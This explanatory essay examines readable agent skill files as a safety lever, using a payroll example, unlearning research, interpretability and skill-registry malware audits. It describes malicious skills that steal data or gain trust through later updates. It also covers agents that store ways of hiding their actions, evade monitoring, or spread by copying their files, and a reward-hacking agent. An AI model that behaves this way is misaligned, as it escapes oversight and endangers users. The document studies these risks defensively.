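# Externalized agent skills as a safety lever: inspecting, editing and removing what an agent knows how to do

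## What is an externalized skill, and where else can an agent's know-how sit?

An externalized skill is procedural know-how stored outside an AI model, as text or code, that an agent loads when a task requires it. An agent here is a large language model running in a loop with tools. The model reads a request, chooses an action such as running a command or querying a database, reads the result, and continues until it judges the task finished. The first language-model systems got nearly all their abilities from training, but developers have since moved much of the know-how into files that people can open, change and delete. This matters for AI safety because an ability in a readable file may be easier to inspect, correct and remove than one acquired in training. Whether it is easier depends on where the know-how is stored, and a single agent usually has it in several places.

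### The places

The first place is the model's weights, the numerical parameters learned in training. They hold general abilities, such as writing Python or knowing what a payslip is, but nobody can read them as instructions. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of how developers have moved work out of the model, says that relying on the weights is fast and works well across many tasks without special setup. But changing even one fact takes retraining or a targeted edit, and either can disturb other abilities. The weights are also hard to audit, because the relevant knowledge is spread across billions of parameters.

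Know-how can also sit in the context, the text the model reads during the current run: the developer's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, any documents, and the results of earlier actions. A procedure typed into a prompt takes effect immediately and doesn't change the weights. But it is lost when the session ends, and models use material in the middle of a long context less well than material near the beginning or end.

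Stored memory is what the surrounding software saves between sessions, such as unfinished work, records of past runs, general facts and user preferences. Memory and skills can look alike on disk, but Zhou and colleagues distinguish them by function. They treat memory as the evidence of what happened, and say a skill begins when a person or the agent turns part of that evidence into an explicit procedure for reuse. For example, an agent could use the log of last month's payroll run, which is memory, to write a page explaining how to run payroll, which is a skill.

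That page is a skill file, and it often comes with bundled code. The model has to interpret the instructions, while the code runs directly. The harness is the ordinary software around all of this that runs the agent's loop, saves its memory, connects its tools and enforces permissions.

*SoK* (Jiang, Li et al., 2026), a survey that tries to organize the vocabulary, defines a skill as a tuple S = (C, π, T, R). The applicability condition C returns 1 if the skill fits the agent's observations and current goal, and 0 if not. The policy π maps observations and the history so far to the next action or to another skill. T is the termination condition, and R is the interface through which other programs call the skill, which consists of a name, parameters and a return type. The survey distinguishes skills from tools, which are single operations with no decisions inside them, from plans, which serve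 one session, and from prompt templates, which have neither an applicability condition nor a termination condition. Most real skill files are looser than this definition. Their applicability condition is usually an English sentence that the model compares with the request, and the common file format does not require parameters or a return type.

### A payroll skill and how an agent loads it

Take an invented company whose finance department uses an agent for routine work. One of its skills, payroll-export, prepares the monthly file that tells the bank whom to pay. It consists of a page of instructions and one script. Shortened, it looks like this:

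```
payroll-export/
  SKILL.md
  scripts/build_bank_file.py

--- SKILL.md ---
name: payroll-export
description: Prepare the monthly payroll file for the bank.
  Use when someone asks to export, send or re-send payroll.

1. Fetch the month's hours from the HR system.
2. Compare headcount with last month. If it differs by
   more than 2%, stop and ask.
3. Run scripts/build_bank_file.py.
4. Check the file total against the payroll ledger.

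Rule: do not upload the file to the bank until the finance
manager has approved the total.
```

Zhou and colleagues divide the content of a skill into operational procedures, decision heuristics and normative constraints. The payroll file has all three, in its numbered steps, its 2% rule of thumb and the approval rule at the bottom. Real files are similar. Microsoft's *Agent Skills*, the documentation for its own agent framework, uses an expense-report skill with a validation script, a policy FAQ and a report template. In *From Registry to Repository*, Gao, Baltes and colleagues (2026) collected about 41,700 skill files from a public registry and from GitHub projects. They read 180 of them closely and found instructions about scope, execution, output checks, the agent's conduct, domain knowledge and coordination with users. The payroll file's subject is less typical, since about 29,450 of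 the collected files concerned software engineering.

The agent loads a skill in stages. Anthropic's *Agent Skills*, the current documentation from the company that created the format, calls this progressive disclosure. At startup the agent's software copies the name and description of every installed skill into the system prompt, which takes about 100 tokens per skill (a token is a word or a piece of one). The name can have at most 64 characters and the description at most 1,024. At this point the system prompt contains one line saying that payroll-export exists and when to use it, but not the 2% rule or the approval.

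When a clerk writes, "Please get the November payroll ready," the model compares the request with the skill descriptions it has. If payroll-export looks relevant, the model runs an ordinary shell command that prints SKILL.md. The instructions enter the context only at that point, and they normally take up less than 5,000 tokens.

Everything else stays on disk until the task needs it. If the instructions mention a reference document, the model can open it and load its text into the context. When the model reaches step 3, it runs build_bank_file.py without loading the code into the context, and receives only what the script prints, perhaps a record count and a total. Anthropic's *Equipping agents for the real world with Agent Skills* (2025), the post that introduced the format, gives two reasons for bundling scripts: generating a sorted list token by token takes far more computation than running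 a sorting algorithm, and code does the same thing each time.

This design leaves two decisions to the model: whether to load a skill and how to carry it out. OpenAI's *Agent Skills*, the documentation for its coding agent Codex, explains that users can make the first decision themselves by naming a skill in the prompt. Codex also caps the initial list of skills at roughly 2% of the context window. When many skills are installed, it shortens their descriptions and may leave some off the list, with a warning. The second decision is harder to take away from the model. Microsoft tells developers to use a skill when they want the AI to work out how to do a task, and to write a fixed workflow when they need to guarantee which steps run and in what order. By that advice, a company that needs step 4 to run before every upload should not rely on a skill file to ensure it.

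### From Voyager to a shared format

Libraries of written skills are older than the SKILL.md file. *Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) introduced an agent that plays the video game Minecraft by writing programs. The agent used OpenAI's GPT-4 without access to its weights. GPT-4 proposed a task suited to the agent's current situation and wrote code to carry it out. The system ran the code and returned the game's feedback and any error messages to GPT-4 for another attempt. A second instance of GPT-4 judged whether the task had succeeded. If it had, the system added the program to the library, indexed by a numerical encoding of its description. If the agent was still stuck after four rounds, it moved on to another task. For each new task, the system retrieved the five most relevant programs and showed them to GPT-4, which could combine them into larger programs.

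Wang and colleagues also ran the agent without its library, which gives an early measurement of how much of its ability was in the written skills. In the main test, the library made little difference for wooden and stone tools. Iron tools took an average of 21 rounds of prompting with the library and 29 without it. Only the full system made a diamond tool, in one run out of three. They then put the agent in a new world with an empty inventory and four unfamiliar tasks. With the library, it succeeded in all twelve attempts, averaging 18 to 21 rounds depending on the task. Without it, the agent succeeded in eleven of twelve but needed 26 to 36 rounds. AutoGPT, a different agent, failed all twelve attempts on its own and succeeded in four when given Voyager's library.

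With only three runs per condition, the exact ratios deserve little weight, though the pattern is fairly clear. The skills saved a lot of work and helped an agent that had not written them. But removing them left most of the agent's abilities intact, because GPT-4 could write working programs again from scratch.

Voyager's skills were code for one game. The format Anthropic launched in October 2025 consists mainly of plain-language instructions, with code optional, so people who don't program can write skills too. Anthropic published the format as an open standard in December 2025. According to the standard's website, Agent Skills, a skill needs little more than a folder containing a SKILL.md file with a name, a description and instructions. The programmer Simon Willison read the specification the day after it was published and called it "deliciously tiny" but also "quite heavily under-specified"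 (Willison, 2025, *Agent Skills*).

Other vendors adopted the format anyway, perhaps partly because there was so little to implement. By October 2026, more than 70 agent platforms had integrated it, including ChatGPT, Cursor and GitHub Copilot, according to Anthropic's *Donating Agent Skills to the Agentic AI Foundation* (2026). Authors had published a million skills, and users had installed them nearly 280 million times. That month, Anthropic handed the standard to the Agentic AI Foundation, a neutral body under the Linux Foundation. Many of these skill files are copies. Among 3,709 skills that Gao and colleagues traced from a project back to the public registry, about 70% matched the registry version almost word for word.

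### Capability, tendency and permission

It is easy to misdescribe what a skill file gives an agent, because "the agent can export payroll" has at least three meanings. It can refer to capability (what the agent can do with a stated level of effort and access), tendency (what it usually does when nobody is pressing it to behave a particular way), or permission (what the surrounding systems allow it to do).

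If the company deletes payroll-export, a strong model with access to the HR system and the bank's format guide might still produce a valid file after an hour of trial and error. The same model might fail if it had only one attempt and no format guide. A claim that deletion "removed the capability" therefore means little unless it specifies how much effort and access the model is allowed.

Zhou and colleagues argue that a skill mostly does not expand what an agent can do. A model may be able to do a job in principle and still skip steps, use its tools inconsistently or stop too early, and a written procedure reduces that variation. Similarly, Jones writes in *Agent Skills*, the foundation's announcement of the donation, that an agent may be able to perform a task but lack a particular team's process for it. On this view, much of payroll-export changes the model's tendencies, steering it towards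 this company's way of doing something it could already roughly do. The view fits general office work better than specialised work. If the file describes something that wasn't in the model's training data, such as an undocumented bank format, it gives the model a new capability.

Permissions are mostly set outside the skill. The rule in the last line of payroll-export is only text, which the model may or may not follow. If the agent holds a working login for the bank, nothing in SKILL.md can stop an upload. Vendor documentation makes the same division. OpenAI's *Build skills* assigns tool sequences and decision points to the skill, and authentication, authorization and controlled actions to the server that provides the tools. *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* (Kirschner, 2026) describes a newer format that packages skills with tool connections, and it leaves permissions, approval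 flows and sandboxing to the program that runs the agent. Microsoft's framework has a setting that makes the agent wait for a person's approval before running any bundled script. For the payroll agent, that setting would work whether or not the model had read the rule, but it would cover only the script in step 3, and the upload would need a separate control.

The format does blur the line with one optional field. Microsoft's documentation says a skill file can use this field to name pre-approved tools, but marks it as experimental and warns that support varies between agents. The program reading the field still decides what effect it has.

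### Four ways to take something away

"Removing" a skill is just as ambiguous. In *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*, a survey of methods for making models and agents forget, Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) warn against treating a deleted record, a suppressed answer and a revoked tool as the same result. Each changes a different part of the system. Unlearning, in the narrow sense, changes another part, the weights, so that the model loses a chosen ability and keeps the rest.

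| Act | In the payroll case | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting a stored record | An administrator deletes the payroll-export folder | The model's general knowledge of payroll, plus any copies and logs |
| Blocking an output | A filter stops replies that contain a bank file | The skill file, the weights, and other ways of expressing the same content |
| Revoking access to a tool | The IT department cancels the agent's bank login | The knowledge of how to build the file |
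| Unlearning from the weights | A developer retrains the model to lose the ability | The skill file, from which the model may pick the procedure up again |

Switching a skill off is weaker than any of these. Codex has a setting that disables a skill without deleting it, so the whole procedure stays on disk, where any person or agent with access to the folder can read it.

Each act also needs its own test. To check a deletion, the administrator looks for the folder and anything derived from it. They test a filter with rephrased requests, and a cancelled login by attempting an upload. To test unlearning, they question the model itself and deliberately try to bring the ability back. Xu and colleagues turn this into a general criterion for any claim of removal: the target's remaining influence must fall below a stated limit, the abilities worth keeping must stay above a stated minimum, and unrelated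 behavior must not shift too far. These conditions must hold for every route by which the target could return, under every kind of access tested, both immediately afterwards and later.

ToolDelete retrains a model to remove its learned ability to use a chosen tool while keeping its other tools and general skills. The supporting evidence is lower performance with the deleted tool, along with tests of the retained tasks and tests for traces of the original training data. This evidence doesn't cover what earlier calls to the tool left in external files or services. A payroll agent treated this way could have lost the skill from its weights and still have access to last month's complete, correctly formatted bank file.

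## Why might readable skills make an agent safer?

The safety case for readable skills starts from a comparison. If training gives an agent a bad habit, its developers have to infer the habit from the agent's behavior and then train again to get rid of it. If the agent has written the same habit into a file, somebody can open the file, find the line and delete it. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

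1. The agent writes down what it learns.
2. People, or other models, can read and understand the text.
3. The text shapes what the agent does.
4. Changing or deleting the text changes what the agent does.
5. The agent learns little of importance anywhere else.

Inspecting a skill, editing it and removing it depend on different parts of this list.

| Lever | In the payroll case | What has to be true |
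|---|---|---|
| Inspection | An auditor reads payroll-export to find out how the agent pays people | The procedure is in the file, the auditor can understand it, and the agent follows it |
| Editing | A manager lowers the headcount threshold from 2% to 1% | All of the above, and the agent's behavior changes to match the new wording |
| Removal | An administrator deletes the folder | The procedure is in the file, the agent acts differently without it, and it has not learned the procedure elsewhere |

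An administrator could remove a skill stored as unreadable numbers just as effectively as one stored as text, as long as they knew which file to delete. Inspection requires readable text and an agent that follows its files, which agents often don't do.

If an auditor finds a skill that tells the agent to skip the finance manager's approval, that is a problem whatever else the agent knows. But finding nothing wrong in the skills doesn't establish that the agent is safe unless its weights and other stores are also free of problems.

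Even when text shapes an agent's behavior overall, some edits may not have the expected effect. If someone deletes step 4 from payroll-export, the model may still check the total against the ledger, because it learned in training that careful accountants do this. That habit is harmless, but a bad one could survive an edit in the same way.

### Beliefs and plans written as sentences

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2023), two philosophers, made an early version of the argument in an essay for Open Philanthropy's AI Worldviews Contest. They discussed language agents, which combine a language model with files that list the agent's beliefs, desires, plans and observations in ordinary language. Their main example was Smallville, a simulated town of such agents. Each resident had a written backstory with a job, relationships and goals. The software kept a running record of the resident's observations.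 The language model picked out the important entries, drew general conclusions from them and wrote a plan for the day. One resident, Sam Moore, woke up intending to run in a local election and spent the day asking neighbors for their votes, and anyone could find out why by reading his goal and plan.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini contrast this with agents that learn a goal from a numerical reward. In one experiment, researchers wanted an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one, and rewarded it according to the height of the red brick's underside. The agent learned to flip the red brick over instead. A developer could tell a language agent to put the red brick on the blue one, and the model would not treat flipping the brick as stacking it.

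People explain one another's actions by beliefs and desires, even though human neurons are hard to interpret. Written plans would allow the same kind of explanation for agents, but the neural network itself would remain as opaque as before.

They also expect written plans to make dangerous agents easier to catch. The model's weights don't change while the agent is operating, so a model with a long-term scheme of its own would have to keep it in the agent's memory, where others could read it. Even a weaker AI system could do the checking. Their case also relied partly on the assumption that the model inside the agent would have no information about its role and would not know that its answers were controlling anything. That is less plausible now, because the system prompt of a current agent lists its tools and skills, which makes the role fairly obvious.

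The essay puts illustrative numbers on the benefit. It starts from an estimate that Carlsmith published in 2021, which multiplies four probabilities, each conditional on the ones before it and on the arrival of artificial general intelligence:

- 0.4 that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe ones that perform similarly
- 0.65 that some systems meet inputs that make them seek power
- 0.4 that the power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers humanity
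- 0.95 that this amounts to an existential catastrophe

The product is about 10%. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini judge that language agents reduce the first and third probabilities "very substantially" and the second "moderately". If "very substantially" means a tenfold cut and "moderately" means a halving, the risk falls to about 0.05%. If they mean cuts of 50% and 25%, it falls to 1.9%. These results differ by a factor of nearly 40, so the calculation mostly shows how much depends on quantities nobody has measured.

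They conceded that language agents might struggle with tasks that require know-how or experimentation, and that developers might then put more money into agents trained by reward. As a compromise, they suggested adding trained modules for narrow tasks. They expected beliefs and plans to stay in text but were much less sure about practical skill. The later success of skill files suggests that people can write down more know-how than the essay allowed for, at least in office work and software.

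### How well can anyone read the weights?

Skills written as text are appealing partly because a neural network's internals are hard to interpret. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out what those internal parts do. A long-standing obstacle is that a single neuron can respond to unrelated things, such as dogs and cars. The leading explanation, called superposition, is that a network with too few neurons for its concepts represents unrelated concepts with the same neurons.

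Two of the largest interpretability groups have moved away from trying to decode networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) announced in December 2025 that Google DeepMind's team was turning from ambitious reverse-engineering to practical problems where it can measure progress. A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) reported a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work likely to help with safety immediately or within about 18 months.

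Anthropic's reason is partly that developers now catch many problems by reading a model's outputs and written reasoning, and Lindsey expects this to become less reliable as models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning. OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This makes tools for looking inside the model more urgent, but it also weakens the case for readable skills. A skill file is an input to the model's thinking, and if the model doesn't write that thinking down, developers can explain less of what the agent does by reading the file.

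*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer approach, which translates a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, into English. The researchers trained two copies of a model together. One copy describes the activations, and the other rebuilds them from the description alone, so the pair does well only if the description contains the relevant information. During an audit of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the descriptions exposed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't include this. The training does not explicitly reward faithful descriptions, so the researchers checked these findings by other methods.

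Activations also exist only while the model is running, so a translation of them can help explain what the model is doing with November's payroll, but it won't list every payroll procedure the model could carry out. An auditor can read a skill file before the agent has done anything.

Some researchers are more hopeful about reading the network itself. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a working hypothesis from the interpretability company Goodfire, Cammarata argues that the field misread its classic evidence. InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network, had almost no understandable neurons in its last layer. Cammarata blames flaws in the network's design, made worse by weak tools. With later design improvements and no change in size or training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer became easy to interpret. Cammarata also believes researchers can now understand most neurons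 in models with up to trillions of parameters.

If this holds up, weights will be much less opaque than people assume when they argue for text. But an auditor who knows what individual neurons respond to still can't read a procedure directly. The auditor would have to infer from many neurons that the model skips the ledger check when a clerk is in a hurry, and a developer would then have to change that without affecting anything else.

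### What an agent may learn to store

An auditor can understand every sentence in a file and still miss the danger. Herd (2025) points out in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment* that an agent can use the same memory to store where reports go, techniques for hiding its actions, and beliefs that change how it applies its values. Herd's example is the belief that AI agents are a type of person. An agent trained to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people would behave quite differently if it came to count some AIs as people. The stored sentence would contain no instruction and mention no harm, and its effect would depend on values in the weights, which the auditor can't read.

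Herd would like to prevent this kind of learning but doubts that anyone can separate it neatly from the useful kind. For example, suppose the payroll agent keeps stopping at the headcount check because the company has hired temporary staff for the holidays. After a few interruptions, it adds a line to its skill file: "Leave temporary staff out of the headcount." The line saves the clerk time and would look sensible to most reviewers, but it would also let someone add fictitious temporary workers to the payroll without setting off the check.

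Herd suggests that researchers could study such changes now by giving existing models simple memory systems and tracking how their beliefs develop in text-based virtual environments. The agents wouldn't need to be very competent. Such tests would show how often seemingly harmless notes lead to harmful behavior, which a reviewer can't tell from the notes alone.

The writing itself may also become harder to read. *When Memories Get Good*, a post about how agents could improve without theoretical breakthroughs, discusses an untested proposal to train models to write better memories for themselves. Developers would need to penalize length to keep the memories within the context window. According to the post, models should get better at both writing and understanding their notes, but the notes might become very dense and hard to read. The training would reward notes that work for the model, whether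 or not a person could follow them.

### Undoing what an agent has learned

Safety testers usually examine a fixed model. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) uses an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, to show what happens when the weights keep changing after release. Some users object when CodeBot refuses a request, most of them for legitimate reasons. CodeBot learns that it should usually comply when users object, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less. Nobody has attacked CodeBot, but the safety report written before its release no longer matches how it behaves.

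The Initiative contrasts this with an agent that looks things up, whose operators can delete a harmful document if the agent retrieves one. Removing harmful patterns from the weights requires changing the model's parameters, which the Initiative believes nobody knows how to do reliably.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, part of a 2026 series of posts about AI systems that keep learning after release, distinguishes two properties of updates. Legible updates let people read what the agent has learned, and bounded updates keep it from drifting arbitrarily far from the version its developers tested. If updates had both properties, developers could read a change in the agent's values in a text file, see when ideas spread from one agent to another, and strip out an agent's memories if it drifted too far. Supporters of this approach would like future agents to resemble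 today's coding agents, which keep persistent memories in natural language and have to make a visible tool call to write a new one. People can then edit the memories or roll them back.

A skill file can be perfectly readable and still change an agent a great deal. Developers can undo weight updates as well as text edits, but restoring a saved copy of the model discards everything it has learned since that copy was made, including the useful parts. With a text file, they can remove one line and keep the rest.

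Storing skills as text also gives developers another place to filter out dangerous material. They sometimes keep it out of a model's training data, but an agent that learns after release could pick it up from users. A malicious user could supply it in small pieces, none of which looks alarming alone. The same post notes that if the agent stores its lessons as text, a filter can check what the agent kept as well as what it read.

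Even with readable skills, testers don't have a fixed agent to test. An agent with months of memories is hard to reproduce in a laboratory, even if every memory is readable, because its later memories depend on particular earlier events. Testers could build an artificial memory of the same size, but it would probably lack those connections. Text does give them a record of what has changed since the last test. The post expresses cautious optimism that ordinary testing will be enough for agents whose learning is text-based and sufficiently bounded.

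### Can enough of the learning stay in text?

The argument so far assumes that an agent can learn what it needs by writing things down. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes doubts this for the most ambitious kind of learning, in which an AI invents new fields and builds further fields on them without human help. Byrnes thinks language models can't do this at all, and that if they can, it is only by continually updating their weights.

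The discussion under Byrnes's *You can't imitation learn how to continual learn* (2026) sets out the reasoning through a thought experiment about a model trained on data with every trace of linear algebra removed, then given linear algebra textbooks in its context. Byrnes predicts that the model could not answer hard questions that go beyond the books, because understanding "has to be in the weights, not the context window".

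For each new token, a model passes the context through a fixed number of layers, and within that pass information moves only from earlier layers to later ones. Someone who wants to understand eigenvectors must first understand matrices, then matrix multiplication. Byrnes argues that a subject made of unfamiliar, interlocking concepts takes more such steps than one pass allows. In Byrnes's view, letting the model take notes doesn't help, because the notes are just more text to understand. The weights haven't changed, so the model has to make sense of everything again at the next token. A human student's brain changes as she reads, so after a few weeks the same page makes sense to her.

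Another participant in the discussion disputed the last step. When a model writes a token, the result of its later layers goes back in at the start of the next pass. A model that has found a helpful way to think about matrices can therefore write it down and build on it, and further training could teach it to write explanations suited to how it processes text. The critic conceded that current models were bad at such learning, but thought that much valuable work, including the automation of AI research, might not need it because training already covers the relevant fields.

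Byrnes acknowledged that nobody had run the experiment. The supporting evidence was indirect. For example, AI companies spend billions of dollars a year on training data, which is consistent with models getting their real understanding from training. But this is weak evidence, because training data would be valuable on almost any theory of how models learn.

The dispute hardly matters for payroll, because payroll-export only describes how one company uses headcounts and ledgers, which are concepts the model already has. Original research is a harder case. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* accepts that readable, bounded learning may be enough for most jobs, but says the most difficult work, such as cancer research, could still require unbounded changes to the weights. It also calls it plausible that companies would keep such agents mostly for internal use. The most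 capable agents, which people might most want to inspect, would then learn in a form that is much harder to read.

Training could also make the readable parts of ordinary agents less important. Early language agents needed a lot of scaffolding, meaning software and prompts that broke a task into steps a person could follow. Critics of this approach expected developers to replace much of the scaffolding with end-to-end training, in which a model practices whole tasks and is rewarded for the result. Because the reward depends on the result, the model may learn to plan internally and rely less on the written steps. Defenders replied that end-to-end training is expensive and that somebody will often get a scaffold working first, as Voyager's developers did in Minecraft. They also expected trained models to keep using recognizably human steps and tools.

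Developments since then give both sides some support. Skill files have spread widely, roughly as the defenders would have hoped. But the newest models can also solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, as the critics feared. And attempts to improve a model by rewriting its prompt instead of changing its weights have not matched the performance of reward-based training, so developers who care mainly about results still have a reason to change the weights.

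### Will text remain the default?

Storing skills as text has commercial advantages unrelated to safety. Developers can debug an agent by reading its notes. A company can also reuse its skill files with a newer model, whereas memories stored as one model's internal numbers might be useless to the next. And adding files to an existing model is simpler than building a new architecture for memory.

Some supporters think these advantages could keep developers using text. Once developers have built tools that rely on readable memories and found ways for several agents to share them, switching becomes difficult, so they would adopt a weight-based method only if it were considerably better. Supporters see a precedent in written reasoning, which developers value enough that they would accept a less readable replacement only for a large gain. On this view, developers have readable learning now largely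 because it is convenient, and their early choices could decide whether they keep it.

The lock-in argument is plausible, but it assumes that the gain from changing the weights stays modest. Some companies are betting that it won't. In Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, an interview with Dan Biderman and Jessy Lin of the start-up Engram, Lin says models are limited less by raw intelligence than by their grasp of new and changing contexts. Engram wants to build that knowledge deep into the weights, as ordinary training does. A company could also keep its skill files and train its model on their contents. The file format would then stay popular, but deleting a file would do much less to remove the skill.

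Storing skills as text also creates a risk, because files are easy to copy. An agent that learns in its weights would need to get those weights out of the company's systems to reproduce itself with everything it has learned, whereas an agent that learns only in text could copy a few files and start another agent with them in context. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes this threat, in which agents spread by copying the files that define their personality and behavior, and acknowledges that text may be more dangerous than weights in this respect. Overall, the post still treats opaque memories shared by many agents as the greater concern, since harmful goals could spread through them without anyone being able to read them.

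## What can a reviewer learn from reading a skill file?

A reviewer can open the payroll-export folder and read its files before the skill runs. SKILL.md gives the skill's purpose and lists its steps. The script, build_bank_file.py, contains the commands that will run, any network addresses written into the code, and the places where it looks for passwords or keys. If the script sent data to an address that belonged to neither the company nor its bank, a careful reader would notice.

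Permissions are harder to find, because skill authors rarely declare them. In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) studied ClawHub, the public skill registry for the open-source agent OpenClaw. They looked for twelve kinds of privileged action, such as running shell commands or reading credentials, and found signs of at least one in 85% of the 64,324 skills they could read. That figure probably overstates how much access the skills use, since a web address in the text could count as a sign. Of the nearly 154,000 signs they found, only 450 came from fields where the author had declared the access, so a reviewer would have to infer the rest from the wording.

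Even a limit declared in the skill file may have no effect. Li, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Secure Agent Skills*, report that Claude Code applies a skill's list of allowed tools when it authorizes tool use, while Anthropic's Agent SDK doesn't read the list. A reviewer therefore has to know which program will run the skill as well as what the file contains.

### Validators, scanners and signatures

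The easiest checks are of format. The standard's validator, skills-ref, checks the syntax of the header that holds the skill's name and description. Another tool, agnix, applies 385 rules covering six agent platforms, according to *What Keeps Agent Skills from Being Reusable?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). A malicious skill can pass such checks if it is well formatted.

*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) describes the three security scanners that ClawHub uses. VirusTotal checks the bundled files with about seventy antivirus engines and reputation services. A static analyzer searches text and code for patterns such as exposed passwords and dangerous commands. SkillSpector, made by Nvidia, combines pattern rules with a language model to judge whether the instructions involve risky or undisclosed uses of authority. Another language model, nearly always GPT-5.5,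 then uses the three results and the skill's origin and moderation history to label the skill clean, suspicious or malicious.

A reviewer can approve the files and record a content hash, a short fingerprint computed from them. If anyone later changes a character, the hash no longer matches, and the version history shows what changed. This matters because, as Li and colleagues point out, the format attaches a user's trust to the skill's identity and not to a particular version. An author can publish a harmless skill, wait for people to install it, and then add something harmful in an update that inherits the original approval. A digital signature also shows who endorsed the files, but neither the hash nor the signature shows what an agent will do with them.

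The scanners often disagree. Koc and colleagues compared three of them on 67,453 skills. At least one scanner flagged 52.8% of the skills, but all three flagged only 0.69%. This is partly because the scanners are designed to detect different things. Of the 206 skills that ClawHub finally labeled malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14. Of the skills it labeled suspicious, SkillSpector had flagged 75.3% and VirusTotal 12.7%. Antivirus engines are good at finding malware in a bundled program, but they are of little use for detecting an instruction that gives an agent too much authority.

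Xiong and Zhang measured the scanners' accuracy by having two annotators label 180 ClawHub skills without seeing the scanners' results. After discussing their disagreements, the annotators agreed that 69 skills needed human review. The scanners detected an estimated 22% to 61% of the skills that needed review. These estimates cover only 276 skills whose files the researchers could match exactly to an archive, and "needs review" is a broader category than "malicious."

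Scanners that catch more malicious skills may also raise more false alarms. In a test reported in *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026), Cisco's Skill Scanner detected 73 of 80 malicious skills but also flagged 33 of 60 harmless ones. Adding a small language model reduced detections to 68 and increased false alarms to 40, though a larger model might do better.

Many false alarms come from rules that flag normal behavior. *Scientific Agent Skills* (2026), which describes a skill library for researchers, reports that some rules meant to catch data theft also flagged skills for reading their own access key and calling their own service, as many legitimate skills do.

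### Why the counts differ

Published estimates of the share of public skills that are bad range from under 1% to over 90%, depending mainly on what "bad" means. *Do Not Mention This to the User* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) looked for confirmed malicious behavior. *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) collected 238,180 skills and compared the results of different scanners. The security companies Koi and Snyk ran smaller audits, and Zhang and colleagues looked for ordinary quality faults.

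| Who counted | Sample | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 98,380 skills from two community registries | Malicious behavior, confirmed by running the skill and reviewing it by hand | 157 (0.16%) |
| Koc and colleagues | 67,453 skills on ClawHub | The registry's automated verdict | 206 malicious (0.3%), 25,504 suspicious (37.8%) |
| Koi | 2,857 skills on ClawHub | Malicious skills | 341 (11.9%) |
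| Snyk | 3,984 skills on ClawHub and Skills.sh | Critical security flaws | 13.4% |
| Holzbauer and colleagues | Skills on ClawHub and Skills.sh | Alerts from any one marketplace scanner | 3.8% to 41.9%, depending on the scanner |
| Zhang and colleagues | 138,133 skill files, mostly from GitHub | Any of 31 quality faults | 91.8% |

Liu and colleagues set the strictest standard of evidence. They first searched the skills for 14 suspicious patterns, using text matching and a language model, and found 4,287 candidates. They ran each candidate in an isolated container with fake credentials and recorded its network traffic and file access. Two researchers then reviewed the 762 skills that had done something suspicious and confirmed 157 cases. More than half of these came from a single actor impersonating well-known brands. The registries removed all 157 after the researchers reported them.

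The 0.16% is best read as a minimum. The researchers never ran the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern, and they limited each test to 60 seconds, so they would have missed malicious behavior that began later. But an alert alone is weak evidence that a skill is malicious. At most 1.1% of the skills flagged by the best method using only static analysis were malicious.

Holzbauer and colleagues reached a similar conclusion using a different method. Five scanners examined the same 27,111 skills; 8,402 were flagged by at least one scanner, and 33 by all five. The researchers then sampled 2,887 skills that both Cisco's scanner and their own language-model analysis had rated as risky, and compared each with the GitHub project around it. Only 15 (0.52%) still looked suspicious. That rate applies to the flagged sample, not to all public skills. The sample also excluded ClawHub, whose skills have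 no surrounding project to compare, even though attackers had uploaded hundreds of malicious skills there that winter. A determined attacker could also get past this check by building a convincing project around a malicious skill.

Koi's much higher figure comes from an audit of ClawHub during that attack. Another security company, Antiy, later attributed at least 1,184 malicious skills to twelve accounts, one of which had published 677. Because one account can upload hundreds of skills, the malicious share depends heavily on when and where someone measures it.

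The share flagged also depends on whether one counts skills or projects. On Skills.sh, 19% of skills were flagged by at least one scanner, but 46% of projects contained a flagged skill, because many projects hold several skills.

A "suspicious" label on ClawHub means someone should review the skill before trusting it. One skill with this label controls Roku televisions and comes from a known OpenClaw maintainer. It does what its description says, but it also accepts commands through the messaging app Telegram, which the description doesn't make clear. Reviewers would disagree about whether that is acceptable.

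The large surveys that try to separate malicious skills from carelessly written ones find similarly low rates of malice. Besides the 0.16% and 0.3% in the table, a study that Zhang and colleagues cite found 620 malicious skills among 150,108, or 0.41%. A randomly chosen skill is therefore unlikely to be malicious, but attackers inflate download counts and copy popular names to steer people toward their skills.

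### Ordinary faults also get in the way

Most defective skills are just badly written. Zhang and colleagues collected their 138,133 files from 20,556 code repositories and a registry, and removed exact duplicates. Of these files, 89.3% broke at least one rule that the researchers derived from the official specification and documentation. When they changed the thresholds for faults such as excessive length, the figure stayed between 88.8% and 94.6%.

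Some of these faults are minor, so the results don't show that nine in ten skills fail to work. The second most common fault, found in 44.3% of files, was repeating the skill's name as a heading, which wastes a few words. The detectors also relied largely on text patterns, so they could wrongly flag a security skill that discusses attacks as one that contains an attack. The researchers did not check a sample by hand to see how often this happened.

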